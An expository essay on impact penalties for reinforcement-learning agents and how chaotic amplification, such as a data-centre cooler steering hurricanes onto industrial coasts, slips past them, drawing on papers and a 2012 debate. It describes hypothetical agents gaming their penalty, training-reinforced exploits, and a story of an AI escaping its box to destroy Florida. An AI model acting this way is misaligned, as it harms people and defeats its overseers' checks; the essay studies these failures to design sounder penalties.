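# Deliberate and incidental use of chaotic amplification by AI agents with impact penalties

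## Impact penalties, chaotic systems and a running example

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective in proportion to the agent's measured effect on the world. It is meant to stop the agent from damaging things that its instructions don't mention. The measurement can miss changes that start tiny and grow large later. In weather, for example, a puff of warm air can change where a storm goes weeks later. An agent may therefore cause a large effect without being penalized for it, either because it sought the effect or because it failed to foresee it. The damage may be the same in both cases, but the fix probably differs.

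### The penalized objective

Most of this work assumes reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Instead of the plain reward, the designers have the agent maximize

U − λD

where U scores the task, D measures how far the world has moved from some reference course of events (the baseline), and λ, a number of zero or more, sets the price in task points of each unit of change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that most proposals fit this form. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier written the same thing as u − μR.

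*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. In a version with made-up numbers, the straight route has U = 10, the detour has U = 9 because it takes longer, and breaking the vase adds 4 to D. With no penalty, the robot goes straight. With λ = 0.5, the straight route scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour and the vase survives. Any λ above 0.25 gives the same result.

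Subtracting points for broken vases is not enough, because the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such disruption. Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into a part about the task, which designers get roughly right because they are thinking about the task, and a part about everything else in the environment, where they leave gaps. But people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so "leave things much as they are" is a passable substitute for whatever the designers forgot. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed several impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she sees the work as a minimal form of value alignment, in which an agent that has not learned exactly what people want could at least avoid turning the Earth into paperclips.

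The penalty weight λ can be set too high or too low. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan published *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list of situations for checking whether a proposed penalty produces the behaviour people want. In one of them, a system makes bread from wheat. Grinding wheat into flour is irreversible, so if λ is too high the system never bakes. If λ is too low, a big enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task score and none on the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed λ with one that the method adjusts as the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

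D also needs a baseline to measure change from. Amodei and colleagues call it very naive to use the state of the world when the agent starts, because the agent would then resist every change, including natural ones and ones that other people make. Krakovna gave an example on AXRP in which sushi on a conveyor belt is heading for a person who is about to eat it. An agent penalized for every lost option, whoever caused the loss, has a reason to push the sushi off the belt.

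Researchers therefore mostly use an inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein took this to mean the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. They imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI stayed off" would be a real possibility with real probabilities. Later work usually gives the agent an explicit do-nothing action instead. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the inaction baseline as a common choice in the side-effects literature.

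The inaction baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward the agent can lower D by putting the vase back on the belt. A stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by using, at each moment, what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. But it also removes a useful incentive to prevent delayed side effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized immediately for the vase that the wind will knock over, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues regard this problem as unsolved. They add that inaction is sometimes the dangerous choice, as when the agent is driving a car on a highway.

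*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds (toy simulations on a checkerboard), largely because they require the state of the environment to be observable. Penalizing an agent for disturbing the real atmosphere is therefore a thought experiment, but it is useful because the atmosphere is where comparison with a baseline most obviously fails.

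### Why storms are unpredictable and climates are less so

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially until they are large. Take two copies of such a system that differ at the start by a small amount δ₀. For a while, the gap between them after time t is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(κt)

The long-run average growth rate κ is the Lyapunov exponent. (Textbooks usually write it λ, but λ already appears in the penalty.) When κ is positive, the gap between neighbouring histories doubles every 0.69/κ units of time.

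The best-known figure for weather comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who asked in a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts that Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting the position and intensity of cyclones double about every three days, which makes κ about 0.23 per day. At that rate, a one-metre error in a storm's position grows to a thousand kilometres after 20 doublings, or 60 days. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 30 days.

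The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in individual clouds double faster than errors in cyclones, errors in small turbulent eddies double faster still, and errors at small scales spread to larger ones. Palmer illustrates Lorenz's argument with a weather model that forecasts well for 7 days. Halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, the next halving adds 1.75, and so on, so the forecast range approaches a limit of 14 days. If that is right, shrinking the initial disturbance never extends the horizon much past two weeks, unless the disturbance is exactly zero. The argument rests on physical reasoning, and when Palmer wrote, nobody had proved it from the equations of fluid flow.

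Two weeks is an average, and possibly a pessimistic one. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes adjusting the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model until it reproduced past weather skilfully at least 33 days out. The same adjusted conditions gave smaller improvements in an independent model. The adjustment relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, so this was not a 33-day forecast, but it suggests that the starting state constrains later weather for longer than is usually assumed. It is much harder to say whether an agent could use this to steer a storm.

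The climate stays about the same in both histories. The gap between them stops growing once they are as unlike as two randomly chosen states of the same atmosphere. After that, each history goes on producing storms and calm spells at about the same rates, but in a different order and in different places. Similarly, a slightly different shake of the hand changes every roll of a die but leaves the average of a thousand rolls close to 3.5. A flap of a wing can relocate a hurricane, but the number of hurricanes in a typical decade changes only if something changes the odds, as extra greenhouse gas does.

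Some quantities need more averaging than others to remove the effects of chaos. Rosser (2019), in a blog account of a conference talk, describes climate simulations in which small changes to the starting conditions did not change the projected global warming but greatly changed the regional projections. The Great Plains of the United States warmed strongly in one run and cooled in another. This second-hand account is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but averages over smaller regions should retain more of the chaos.

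### Coarse-graining

Suppose D measures how far the detailed state of the atmosphere differs from its state under the inaction baseline. Within weeks of any action, nearly every air molecule is in a different place than it would have been under the baseline, so every action gets about the same maximum value, D_max. Subtracting λD_max from the utility of every action leaves their order unchanged, so if the agent acts, it picks the action with the highest U, as it would without a penalty. Only doing nothing avoids the penalty. According to Lindner and colleagues, the agent never acts if λ is high, and if λ is low enough to let it act, the penalty fails to distinguish harmful side effects from chaotic changes.

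The usual answer is coarse-graining, which means measuring only summary variables and ignoring finer detail. Armstrong and Levinstein sort possible worlds into cells, where two worlds share a cell if they agree on a long list of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one complete set of values on that list, X for "the AI was turned on" and ¬X for "it was not". One version of their penalty is

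R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

or in words, the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any cell. The list has to be coarse enough to ignore the positions of atoms. It also has to be enormous, with millions or billions of entries, so that an AI cannot gain much power without disturbing some of them.

Even a reasonable summary variable can leave out what people care about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells an argument about an AI that measures impact by the movement of large objects. The AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, and that within a billion years the planets will be far from where they would otherwise have been. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would have little impact by comparison.

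Coarse-graining does not remove the effects of chaos either, because small causes sometimes change the summary variables. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins. The winner of an election is too important to count as fine detail. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's choice should still count as low impact, because many other trifles could have changed the result of such a close election. Filan is less sure, and worries that an agent free to decide many close outcomes could strongly influence how the world turns out.

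### The data centre and the hurricanes

Two of Filan's test cases combine these ideas. In both, a system must cool a data centre on Earth, where almost anything it does will disturb the atmosphere.

Filan calls one of them "Chaotic Weather". The system can do nothing, cool the data centre in the normal way, or cause a new ice age. The ice age cools the data centre more efficiently, and Filan stipulates that it changes the positions and momenta of air molecules by the same amount as normal cooling does. A penalty on changes to molecules is therefore equal for both, and the ice age scores higher on U. Filan suggests measuring average momenta over regions instead of the momenta of individual molecules. This coarse-graining looks promising here because an ice age changes the climate itself, which should show up in the averages.

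"Chaotic Hurricanes" is meant to be harder. Whatever the system does causes hurricanes in some places and prevents others, while the total number stays roughly constant. The system again has three options. It can do nothing. It can cool the data centre normally, in which case some hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. Or it can engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes, which would destroy their ability to emit the greenhouse gases that warm the planet and make the data centre hard to cool, while leaving the data centre mostly unharmed. Filan wants the system to cool normally, so a good penalty has to distinguish normal cooling from the attack without making the system do nothing. Counting hurricanes doesn't help, because the number is roughly the same in every option. How each published penalty scores the case depends on what it puts into D.

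Filan returned to this contrast when interviewing Krakovna for AXRP. Filan suggested that a butterfly that changes all of the Earth's weather a year from now probably should not count as having a side effect, but someone who deliberately sends a hurricane at an important city should. Filan then asked what separates the two cases, apart from people caring about one and not the other. Krakovna replied that an impact measure probably cannot both ignore human values and be useful. That answer addresses which outcomes matter but not how the agent came to produce them, and the data centre can cause storms over industrial coasts in two quite different ways.

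Suppose the system has a very good model of the atmosphere. It searches through schedules of fan speeds and vent openings, finds one that leads the hurricanes to strike industrial regions, and picks it for that reason. Unmeasured amplification is the growth of a small push into a large effect that the penalty does not count, and deliberate exploitation is choosing an action for the sake of that effect.

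Or suppose the system picks the same schedule for ordinary engineering reasons, without predicting how the warm exhaust will affect the weather. Weeks later, a hurricane that would have dissipated at sea under the inaction baseline flattens an industrial port instead. Emissions fall, the data centre eventually becomes a little easier to cool, and the system incurs no penalty. This is incidental exploitation, in which the system gains from an unpenalised effect that it neither predicted nor aimed at.

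## What makes an exploitation deliberate or incidental

Both data-centre systems run the same fan schedule, so watching the fans will not show which one is running. Because they differ in what they would have done in other circumstances, an investigator can tell them apart by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the schedule changes.

### Three tests

If the world's industries had already stopped emitting greenhouse gases, hurricanes over factories would not help cool the data centre. A system that chose its schedule to hit the factories would then switch to whatever cools the building best, while a system that chose the same schedule for ordinary engineering reasons would keep it.

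Suppose instead that emissions stay as they were, but some outside process scrambles every storm's path, so the fans no longer influence where any storm lands. The steering system stops again, and the other continues. Unlike ending emissions, scrambling also exposes a system that uses hurricanes for some other purpose, such as destroying a competitor's data centre.

A third change is to extend the penalty to hurricanes by adding to D every landfall that would not have happened under the inaction baseline. If λ is high enough, the steering system stops. A system that predicts no effect of its fans on the weather expects no extra penalty, so it keeps its schedule. A system that picked its schedule for engineering reasons but also predicted the hurricane would ignore the other two changes and respond to this one, because it was not aiming at the port but had the information it needed to spare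 it. Extending the penalty therefore tests whether a system foresaw the hurricane, while ending emissions and scrambling the storms test whether it was aiming at the port.

All of this assumes that the system learns of the change. If it didn't know that the factories had closed, it would keep steering storms at them.

### Formal accounts of aim

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work with causal influence diagrams, which draw a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. For the data centre, the chain runs

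fan schedule → hurricane paths → emissions → temperature → utility

The question is whether the agent could use one of the middle nodes as a tool. Let the system run its best schedule, but imagine the hurricanes going where some other schedule f would have sent them, with everything else following from the schedule it really ran. Write U(H_f) for the utility in that imagined case. The hurricanes carry an "instrumental control incentive" if, for every optimal policy, some f makes

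E[U(H_f)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take into account what the system has observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the node to utility. Scrambling the storms breaks that path before the hurricanes, and ending emissions breaks it after them. A mere side effect, with no arrows leading on to utility, carries no incentive even if every optimal policy produces it.

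The path exists for both data-centre systems because the storm makes the building easier to cool, so the inequality separates them better than the arrows do. For a system with no useful observations of the atmosphere, the odds of each hurricane track are the same under every schedule, so in the simplest case the swap doesn't change expected utility and there is no incentive. With good observations and a good weather model, the odds differ between schedules and the incentive appears. In a chaotic channel, the incentive to steer therefore depends on how much the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues add that their diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that drawing one requires knowing the causal structure first.

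An agent's situation can give it an incentive that it doesn't act on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead examines why a particular agent chose its action. It defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends the payout, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but does not intend this, since he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

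Leaving out a refinement for outcomes that occur only in some circumstances, the condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U with Y fixed as under π]

where π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative and Y is a set of outcomes. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality, which keeps irrelevant side effects out of Y.

Suppose the steering schedule earns 8 points for direct cooling and 5 for the strike on industry, while the ordinary schedule earns only 9 for direct cooling. The system chooses to steer, because 13 points beats 9. If the ordinary schedule came with the same strike, it would score 14 and the system would choose it instead, so the system intends the strike. The system that merely disturbs the weather does not intend the strike, because Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot influence.

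A system that foresees the strike and values it slightly is harder to classify. If its schedule earns 9 for cooling and 0.5 for the strike, and the alternative earns 8, it would run the schedule even if industry had already stopped emitting, so by that test it isn't steering. But the formula counts the strike as intended. Guaranteeing the strike raises the alternative to 8.5, and guaranteeing the better cooling raises it to 9. Only the two together reach 9.5, so both belong to Y. If the schedule also used enough extra electricity to lose 0.6 points, its total would fall to 8.9. Matching the cooling would then be enough by itself, and the strike would drop out of Y. Whether the strike counted as intended would therefore depend on how much electricity the schedule used. The rule about sets is meant for cases like Ward and colleagues' Alice, who gives to charity for three reasons, none of them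 sufficient alone, but it also counts welcome side effects as intended. The plain test is more useful for sorting agents by how they will behave once the reward for hurricanes disappears.

Ward and colleagues built their definition on one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The earlier definition first identifies the variables that an agent intends to affect, using much the same comparison. The agent then intends a particular value of such a variable only if it is the best value the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can pick out an outcome the agent has no control over. Suppose the steering schedule usually sends one hurricane into one port, but in rare weather several hurricanes devastate the whole industrial coast whatever the fans do. Suppose also that the devastated coast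 suits the system best. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the devastation but not the strike on the single port, even though it chose the schedule because of that strike. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answer on both points, and is surely right.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let the analyst choose which alternatives to compare. The steering system intends both to cool the building and to hit industry if the alternative is doing nothing, but only to hit industry if the alternative is ordinary cooling. Choosing the alternative is similar to choosing a baseline for an impact penalty, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

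Definitions also differ on whether someone can intend an unlikely outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, and prefer "hopes". Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, follows criminal law, under which an assassin who hits a target from so far away that a hit was improbable still intended to hit it. Otherwise people could attempt improbable crimes with impunity. The legal view is safer for storms, since even a capable system might raise the chance of a strike by only a few percentage points.

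Telling a system about a change can also make a test of its intentions misleading, as Ward and colleagues found with the language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence probably either revealed to the model what it was translating or made it more cautious. Read literally, though, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives and refused because the user already knew. Telling the data-centre system that hurricanes no longer affect its temperature could similarly alert it to a link it had never considered. Changing a simulated world without telling the system avoids this problem, as long as the system can discover the change for itself.

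### Grades between aiming and not knowing

The hurricane also kills people in the port. On all of these accounts, even the steering system does not intend the deaths, because it would steer the same way if everybody had evacuated. It is in the same position as Bob with Alice's car. Classifying effects only as "deliberate" or "incidental" leaves no category for an effect that an agent fully expected but did not want.

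Criminal law has long faced this problem. The *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have adapted, recognizes four mental states. A person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

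All four have counterparts in the data centre. A system acts with purpose if it sends hurricanes at industry to cut emissions. It acts with knowledge if its weather model shows that the cheapest schedule will put a hurricane through the port, and it runs that schedule anyway because it is cheapest. It shows reckless disregard if the model shows only a markedly higher risk to the port and the system gives that risk little weight. Negligence covers a system with no weather model, if a good one was available and somebody should have connected it. A system whose effect on the port nobody could have predicted falls below all four.

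Ashton expects algorithms to commit what would be crimes more often as side effects than as aims, which makes the middle grades important. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds the second grade, which lawyers call oblique intent, to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. The standard legal example is an owner who bombs their own aircraft for the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton defines a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold C, either given the action or given that the agent achieves its aim. The second condition matters when success is unlikely. If a bomb has a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works. Similarly, a steering system may have only a 2 percent chance of bringing a hurricane ashore in a crowded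 port, but people will almost certainly die if it succeeds.

Recklessness is harder to define for a machine. Ashton points out that the definition requires an outside standard of acceptable risk that varies with the severity of the harm, and that small risks accumulate when a machine repeats them. A schedule with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, run daily, has about a 31 percent chance of at least one disaster in a year. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which deals with what companies know, treats running an automated system despite clear evidence of its unreliability as reckless. By that standard, the data-centre system would be reckless if it relied on its weather module even though the module had been failing its checks, whether or not it had predicted any particular hurricane.

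### When training did the searching

All four grades assume that the agent makes predictions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that intentions are easy to establish in older designs, which base decisions on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but much harder to establish in learned systems, where these are not explicit. Some reinforcement learners are "model-free", which means that training adjusts how likely they are to take each action without giving them an explicit model of its effects.

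Imagine a model-free controller trained in a simulator that includes the atmosphere and the economy. Certain fan settings in certain weather lead to hurricanes over industry, then to cooler years and more reward, and training strengthens those settings. The finished controller maps sensor readings to fan speeds and may represent nothing about hurricanes. This is a reinforced exploit, a behaviour that training strengthened because it paid, whether or not the agent represents why it pays. (How training comes to reward such behaviour is a separate question.)

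*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tries to apply a legal philosopher's definition of intent to a model-free agent. Under this definition, a person intends a result when they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward can stand in for wanting. Training that makes the act more likely because it led to the result can loosely stand in for belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since the agent has no model that could represent the result.

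These tests can also go wrong. Ward and colleagues apply theirs to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When experimenters placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although training had rewarded getting it. An agent trained with coins in varied places did respond to where the coin was. The storm-making controller would resemble the first agent. If all emissions ended, it would keep sending hurricanes at idle factories, which would make it look like the system that merely disturbs the weather.

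The remedy is to apply the test to training as well as to the finished agent, by retraining the controller in a simulator where emissions have already ended. If the storm-making settings disappear, the original training had selected for the storms, but if the controller learns the same settings again, they were chosen for ordinary engineering reasons.

| Why the system runs the schedule | Emissions have ended | Storm paths are scrambled | Penalty covers hurricanes | Closest legal grade |
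|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the strike | Switches | Switches | Switches if λ is high enough | Purpose |
| It foresees the strike and accepts it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Switches if λ is high enough | Knowledge |
| It disregards evidence of risk | Keeps it | Keeps it | Switches only if the evidence enters its planning | Recklessness |
| It does not foresee the strike | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Negligence or no fault |
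| Training reinforced the settings | Keeps it until retrained | Keeps it until retrained | Keeps it until retrained | None that fits well |

### Why aim changes the expected harm

The grades also differ in how much harm to expect before the event.

Suppose that in any season a major hurricane has a 10 percent chance of hitting the port if the system does nothing. Blind cooling produces a different weather history, drawn from the same climate, so the chance is still 10 percent. Once the two histories have become independent, the cooling causes a hit that inaction would have avoided in 9 percent of seasons (0.1 × 0.9) and prevents a hit in another 9 percent. These effects are individually enormous but cancel in expectation. The expected harm is unchanged even if one catastrophic storm counts as worse than many small ones, because the odds of every kind of season stay the same. A system that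 steered the weather and raised the chance of a hit to 15 percent would add one hit every 20 seasons on average.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame captures the difference. Apart from a discount when the alternative would have been costly, the blame for an outcome φ from doing a instead of a′ is

max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′))

which is 0 for blind cooling and 0.05 for steering. A blind system that understands chaos knows that its exhaust will sooner or later send a hurricane somewhere terrible. That doesn't make it reckless, because no alternative has better odds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the probabilities to be those the agent should have had, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. If a good forecast would have distinguished the schedules and the system ignored it, some blame returns.

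Philosophers discuss the same cancellation under the name of cluelessness. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) raised it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the reasoning. Many acts affect who will be born, including trivial acts that lead up to weightier ones. Their effects spread through all later history in ways nobody can trace, so we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. If consequences decide what is right, we seem to have almost no idea what to do.

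Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 by separating simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, there is no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good than bad, so a principle of indifference gives the two equal probability and the unforeseen effects don't change the decision. In a complex case, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

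That dispute applies less to the hurricanes than to most of Lenman's examples. Equal odds are easy to challenge when they are based on ignorance, but here they follow from the physics of a chaotic system whose long-run behaviour meteorologists can measure. The argument holds only if the exhaust doesn't change the climate, and it covers only the weather. If a relocated hurricane changes an election, no comparable record gives the odds that the result will be good or bad, and the case begins to look complex.

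Steered effects have an expected direction because the agent's planning or, for a reinforced exploit, its training selected them. The controller that represents nothing about hurricanes is therefore as dangerous to the port as a planner that shifts the odds equally far. The direction depends on the goal, so deliberate exploitation of chaos could also save lives, for example by steering hurricanes out to sea.

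### Fragile systems

The cancellation depends on the atmosphere being about as good after a random disturbance as before it. This is not true of a database such as a bank's ledger, which people have worked to make correct. Each account has one correct balance and a vast number of possible wrong ones, so an agent that overwrites a few numbers at random will almost never improve the ledger. The error can also grow as other programs copy the wrong numbers into invoices, tax records and credit reports.

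Ecosystems are often fragile in the same way. Species have adapted to one another, so removing one at random is more likely to harm the species that depend on it than to help the whole. Some ecosystems recover from disturbance and a few benefit, so the bias towards harm is weaker than in a ledger. A port is also fragile, and blind cooling does no expected harm there only because it leaves the odds of a hurricane unchanged.

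In a fragile system, an agent that foresees none of the consequences of its actions can still do a great deal of expected harm, and may do more than an agent that aims for a particular outcome. For example, a thief who alters a single balance needs the rest of the ledger to keep working, but a carelessly written clean-up script may have no safeguard that keeps the other accounts intact.

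## Which penalties charge for unforeseen effects and which for steered ones

The data-centre system that steers hurricanes toward industry and the one that only disturbs the weather both change where storms land. A useful penalty would penalize the first heavily while still letting the second cool the building. Whether it does so depends on how D compares what happens when the agent acts with the baseline.

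### Twenty regions

Suppose there are twenty coastal regions, ten industrial and ten almost empty. If the system does nothing, each has an independent 0.5 chance of a hurricane this season. (Real odds are much lower, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Ordinary cooling changes which regions the storms hit but leaves every region's chance at 0.5. Steering raises the chance to 0.9 in the industrial regions and lowers it to 0.1 in the empty ones.

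One possible penalty counts the regions whose outcome differs from what would have happened under inaction. Chaos has made the two histories independent, so the baseline outcome in each region is like a separate coin toss. Under ordinary cooling, the actual outcome is also a fair toss, so the two disagree half the time and the expected count is 10. Under steering, an industrial region disagrees with its baseline with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability for an empty region is also 0.5, so the expected count is still 10, and only inaction would score 0. The spread of the count is the same too, so even a thousand seasons of counts would not reveal the steering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, concluded that if anything the system does will rearrange the weather, it may as well rearrange it to suit itself.

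The tie does not depend on the choice of 0.5. If every region has the same baseline chance b, and the agent changes the chance in region i to qᵢ, the expected count is

20b + (1 − 2b) · Σqᵢ

which depends only on the total. Steering that moves hurricanes around without adding any is therefore free. When baseline chances differ between regions, the penalty does respond to steering, but in an odd way. It charges extra for moving storms to coasts that rarely get them and gives a discount for concentrating them on coasts that often do.

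A second penalty compares the expected number of hurricanes. Ordinary cooling gives 20 × 0.5 = 10, and steering gives 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 10. The difference from the baseline is 0 in both cases, as in Filan's hurricane test case. This penalty lets the system cool the building but does not protect the factories.

A third penalty compares probabilities region by region and adds up the shifts. Ordinary cooling scores 0 because it shifts no probabilities, while steering shifts the probability in each of twenty regions by 0.4 and scores 8. Of the three penalties, only this one gives the wanted result of charging for steering but not for ordinary cooling.

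The first and third penalties both compare outcomes with and without the agent's action, but they take the average at different points. Suppose a is the outcome in a region after the agent acts and b is the outcome under inaction, each 1 for a hurricane and 0 for none. The first penalty averages the absolute difference, E|a − b|, and the third takes the absolute difference of the averages, |E[a] − E[b]|. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a blog post that asked for help in defining low impact. If someone suspects that switching on an AI will move a hurricane but has no idea where, the first penalty is already large, while the third stays small until they can predict something about where it will go.

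Philosophers also disagree about whether causing an effect means changing whether it happens or raising its probability. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* applies a range of theories of causation to Lorenz's butterfly, finds that they disagree widely about whether the flap causes the tornado, and attributes this to an indeterminacy in the ordinary idea of causing. An earlier version of the paper argues that over long periods a chaotic system contains a great deal of the first kind of dependence that nobody can track through probabilities. If that is right, "penalize what the agent causes" is an incomplete instruction, and designers have to decide which kind of dependence they mean.

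Armstrong and Levinstein based their penalty on probabilities, measuring the changes one could predict from knowing that the AI was on. Their formula differs slightly from the third penalty because it counts only the complete combination of outcomes whose probability changes most. With twenty regions there are about a million combinations, each with a baseline probability of about one in a million. Steering raises the probability of the most likely one, a hurricane in every industrial region and none elsewhere, to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The penalty is therefore 0 for ordinary cooling and about 0.12 for steering.

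Taken literally, though, this formula works badly with the long list of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want. Adding thirty unrelated coin tosses to the list splits every combination into about a billion finer ones, and the penalty for the same steering falls to about one ten-billionth. They do allow for "softer" versions. Adding up the changes over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.97 for steering on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrelated variables do not change that figure.

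Armstrong's post also suggested ignoring which outcomes become likelier and comparing only the overall shape of the agent's uncertainty, on the theory that a powerful AI with a goal makes the future more predictable. This penalty detects the steering here, since twenty fair tosses have 20 bits of uncertainty and the steered season has only 9.4. But suppose the industrial regions had started at 0.1 and the empty ones at 0.9, and the agent swapped those probabilities. The uncertainty would be the same before and after, so this penalty would miss the attack, while the third penalty would charge 16.

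| What D compares with the baseline | Ordinary cooling | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in each region, mismatches counted | 10 | 10 |
| Expected total of hurricanes | 0 | 0 |
| Probability in each region, shifts added | 0 | 8 |
| Probability of the most-changed combination | 0 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities of all combinations, half the changes added | 0 | 0.97 |
| Bits of uncertainty about the season | 0 | 10.6 |

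### The 2012 argument over butterfly effects

The comments under Armstrong's post contain the first long argument about whether this works. Yudkowsky opened it by predicting that an AI under a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects, forcing the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought that giving an AI a huge penalty over the whole world to minimize would lead it to exert a great deal of power.

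Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was also pessimistic about the project but thought this objection failed. The AI can always do nothing, so if its task score runs from 0 to 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. Designers therefore need only make sure that the penalty is above 1 for the nanotechnology and below 1 for some useful action.

Yudkowsky answered that useful actions would not be penalized less, because even the electrons moving in a sealed computer eventually disturb everything outside it. He illustrated the danger with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI displays "YES", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out of its box, and carefully destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

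Christiano replied that the penalty refers to the AI's beliefs. The sneeze may be causally connected to the hurricane, but the AI assigns the same probability to a hurricane with or without the sneeze, so there is nothing to cancel. Christiano suggested modeling a hurricane as the "exclusive or" of a million small events, which means it happens if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event changes the outcome, but if even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50 percent whatever the AI does.

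A commenter called wedrifid objected that this background probability exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen, and that one fair coin is a special case. An agent that knows a little about every event can learn something from changing one of them. Christiano granted the mathematics but thought the amount negligible, and the model bears this out. If the agent is wrong about each of n other events with probability e, changing its own event moves the hurricane's probability by

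(1 − 2e)ⁿ

With a thousand events and a 1 percent error on each, that is about two in a billion. To move the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in a model with a million events, the agent would have to keep its error on each event to about one in nine million or less. Larger errors are tolerable in the atmosphere over short periods, because small errors take days to grow, but the model still shows why steering needs much better information than disturbing.

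Wedrifid then gave an example that did not rely on weather. The AI sees that the program does halt, and that this amounts to a proof the researchers have not noticed. The proof will lead to new applied physics, then to a new energy technology, and then to one of a few very different futures. The AI can predict the outline of these events, so a single word from it has a large foreseen impact, and refusing to answer may be just as revealing. Yudkowsky thought this settled the matter, since one predictable butterfly effect is enough to give the AI a reason to intervene. In his own example, the AI's answer would have led a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI would then have gone to extreme lengths to reunite them.

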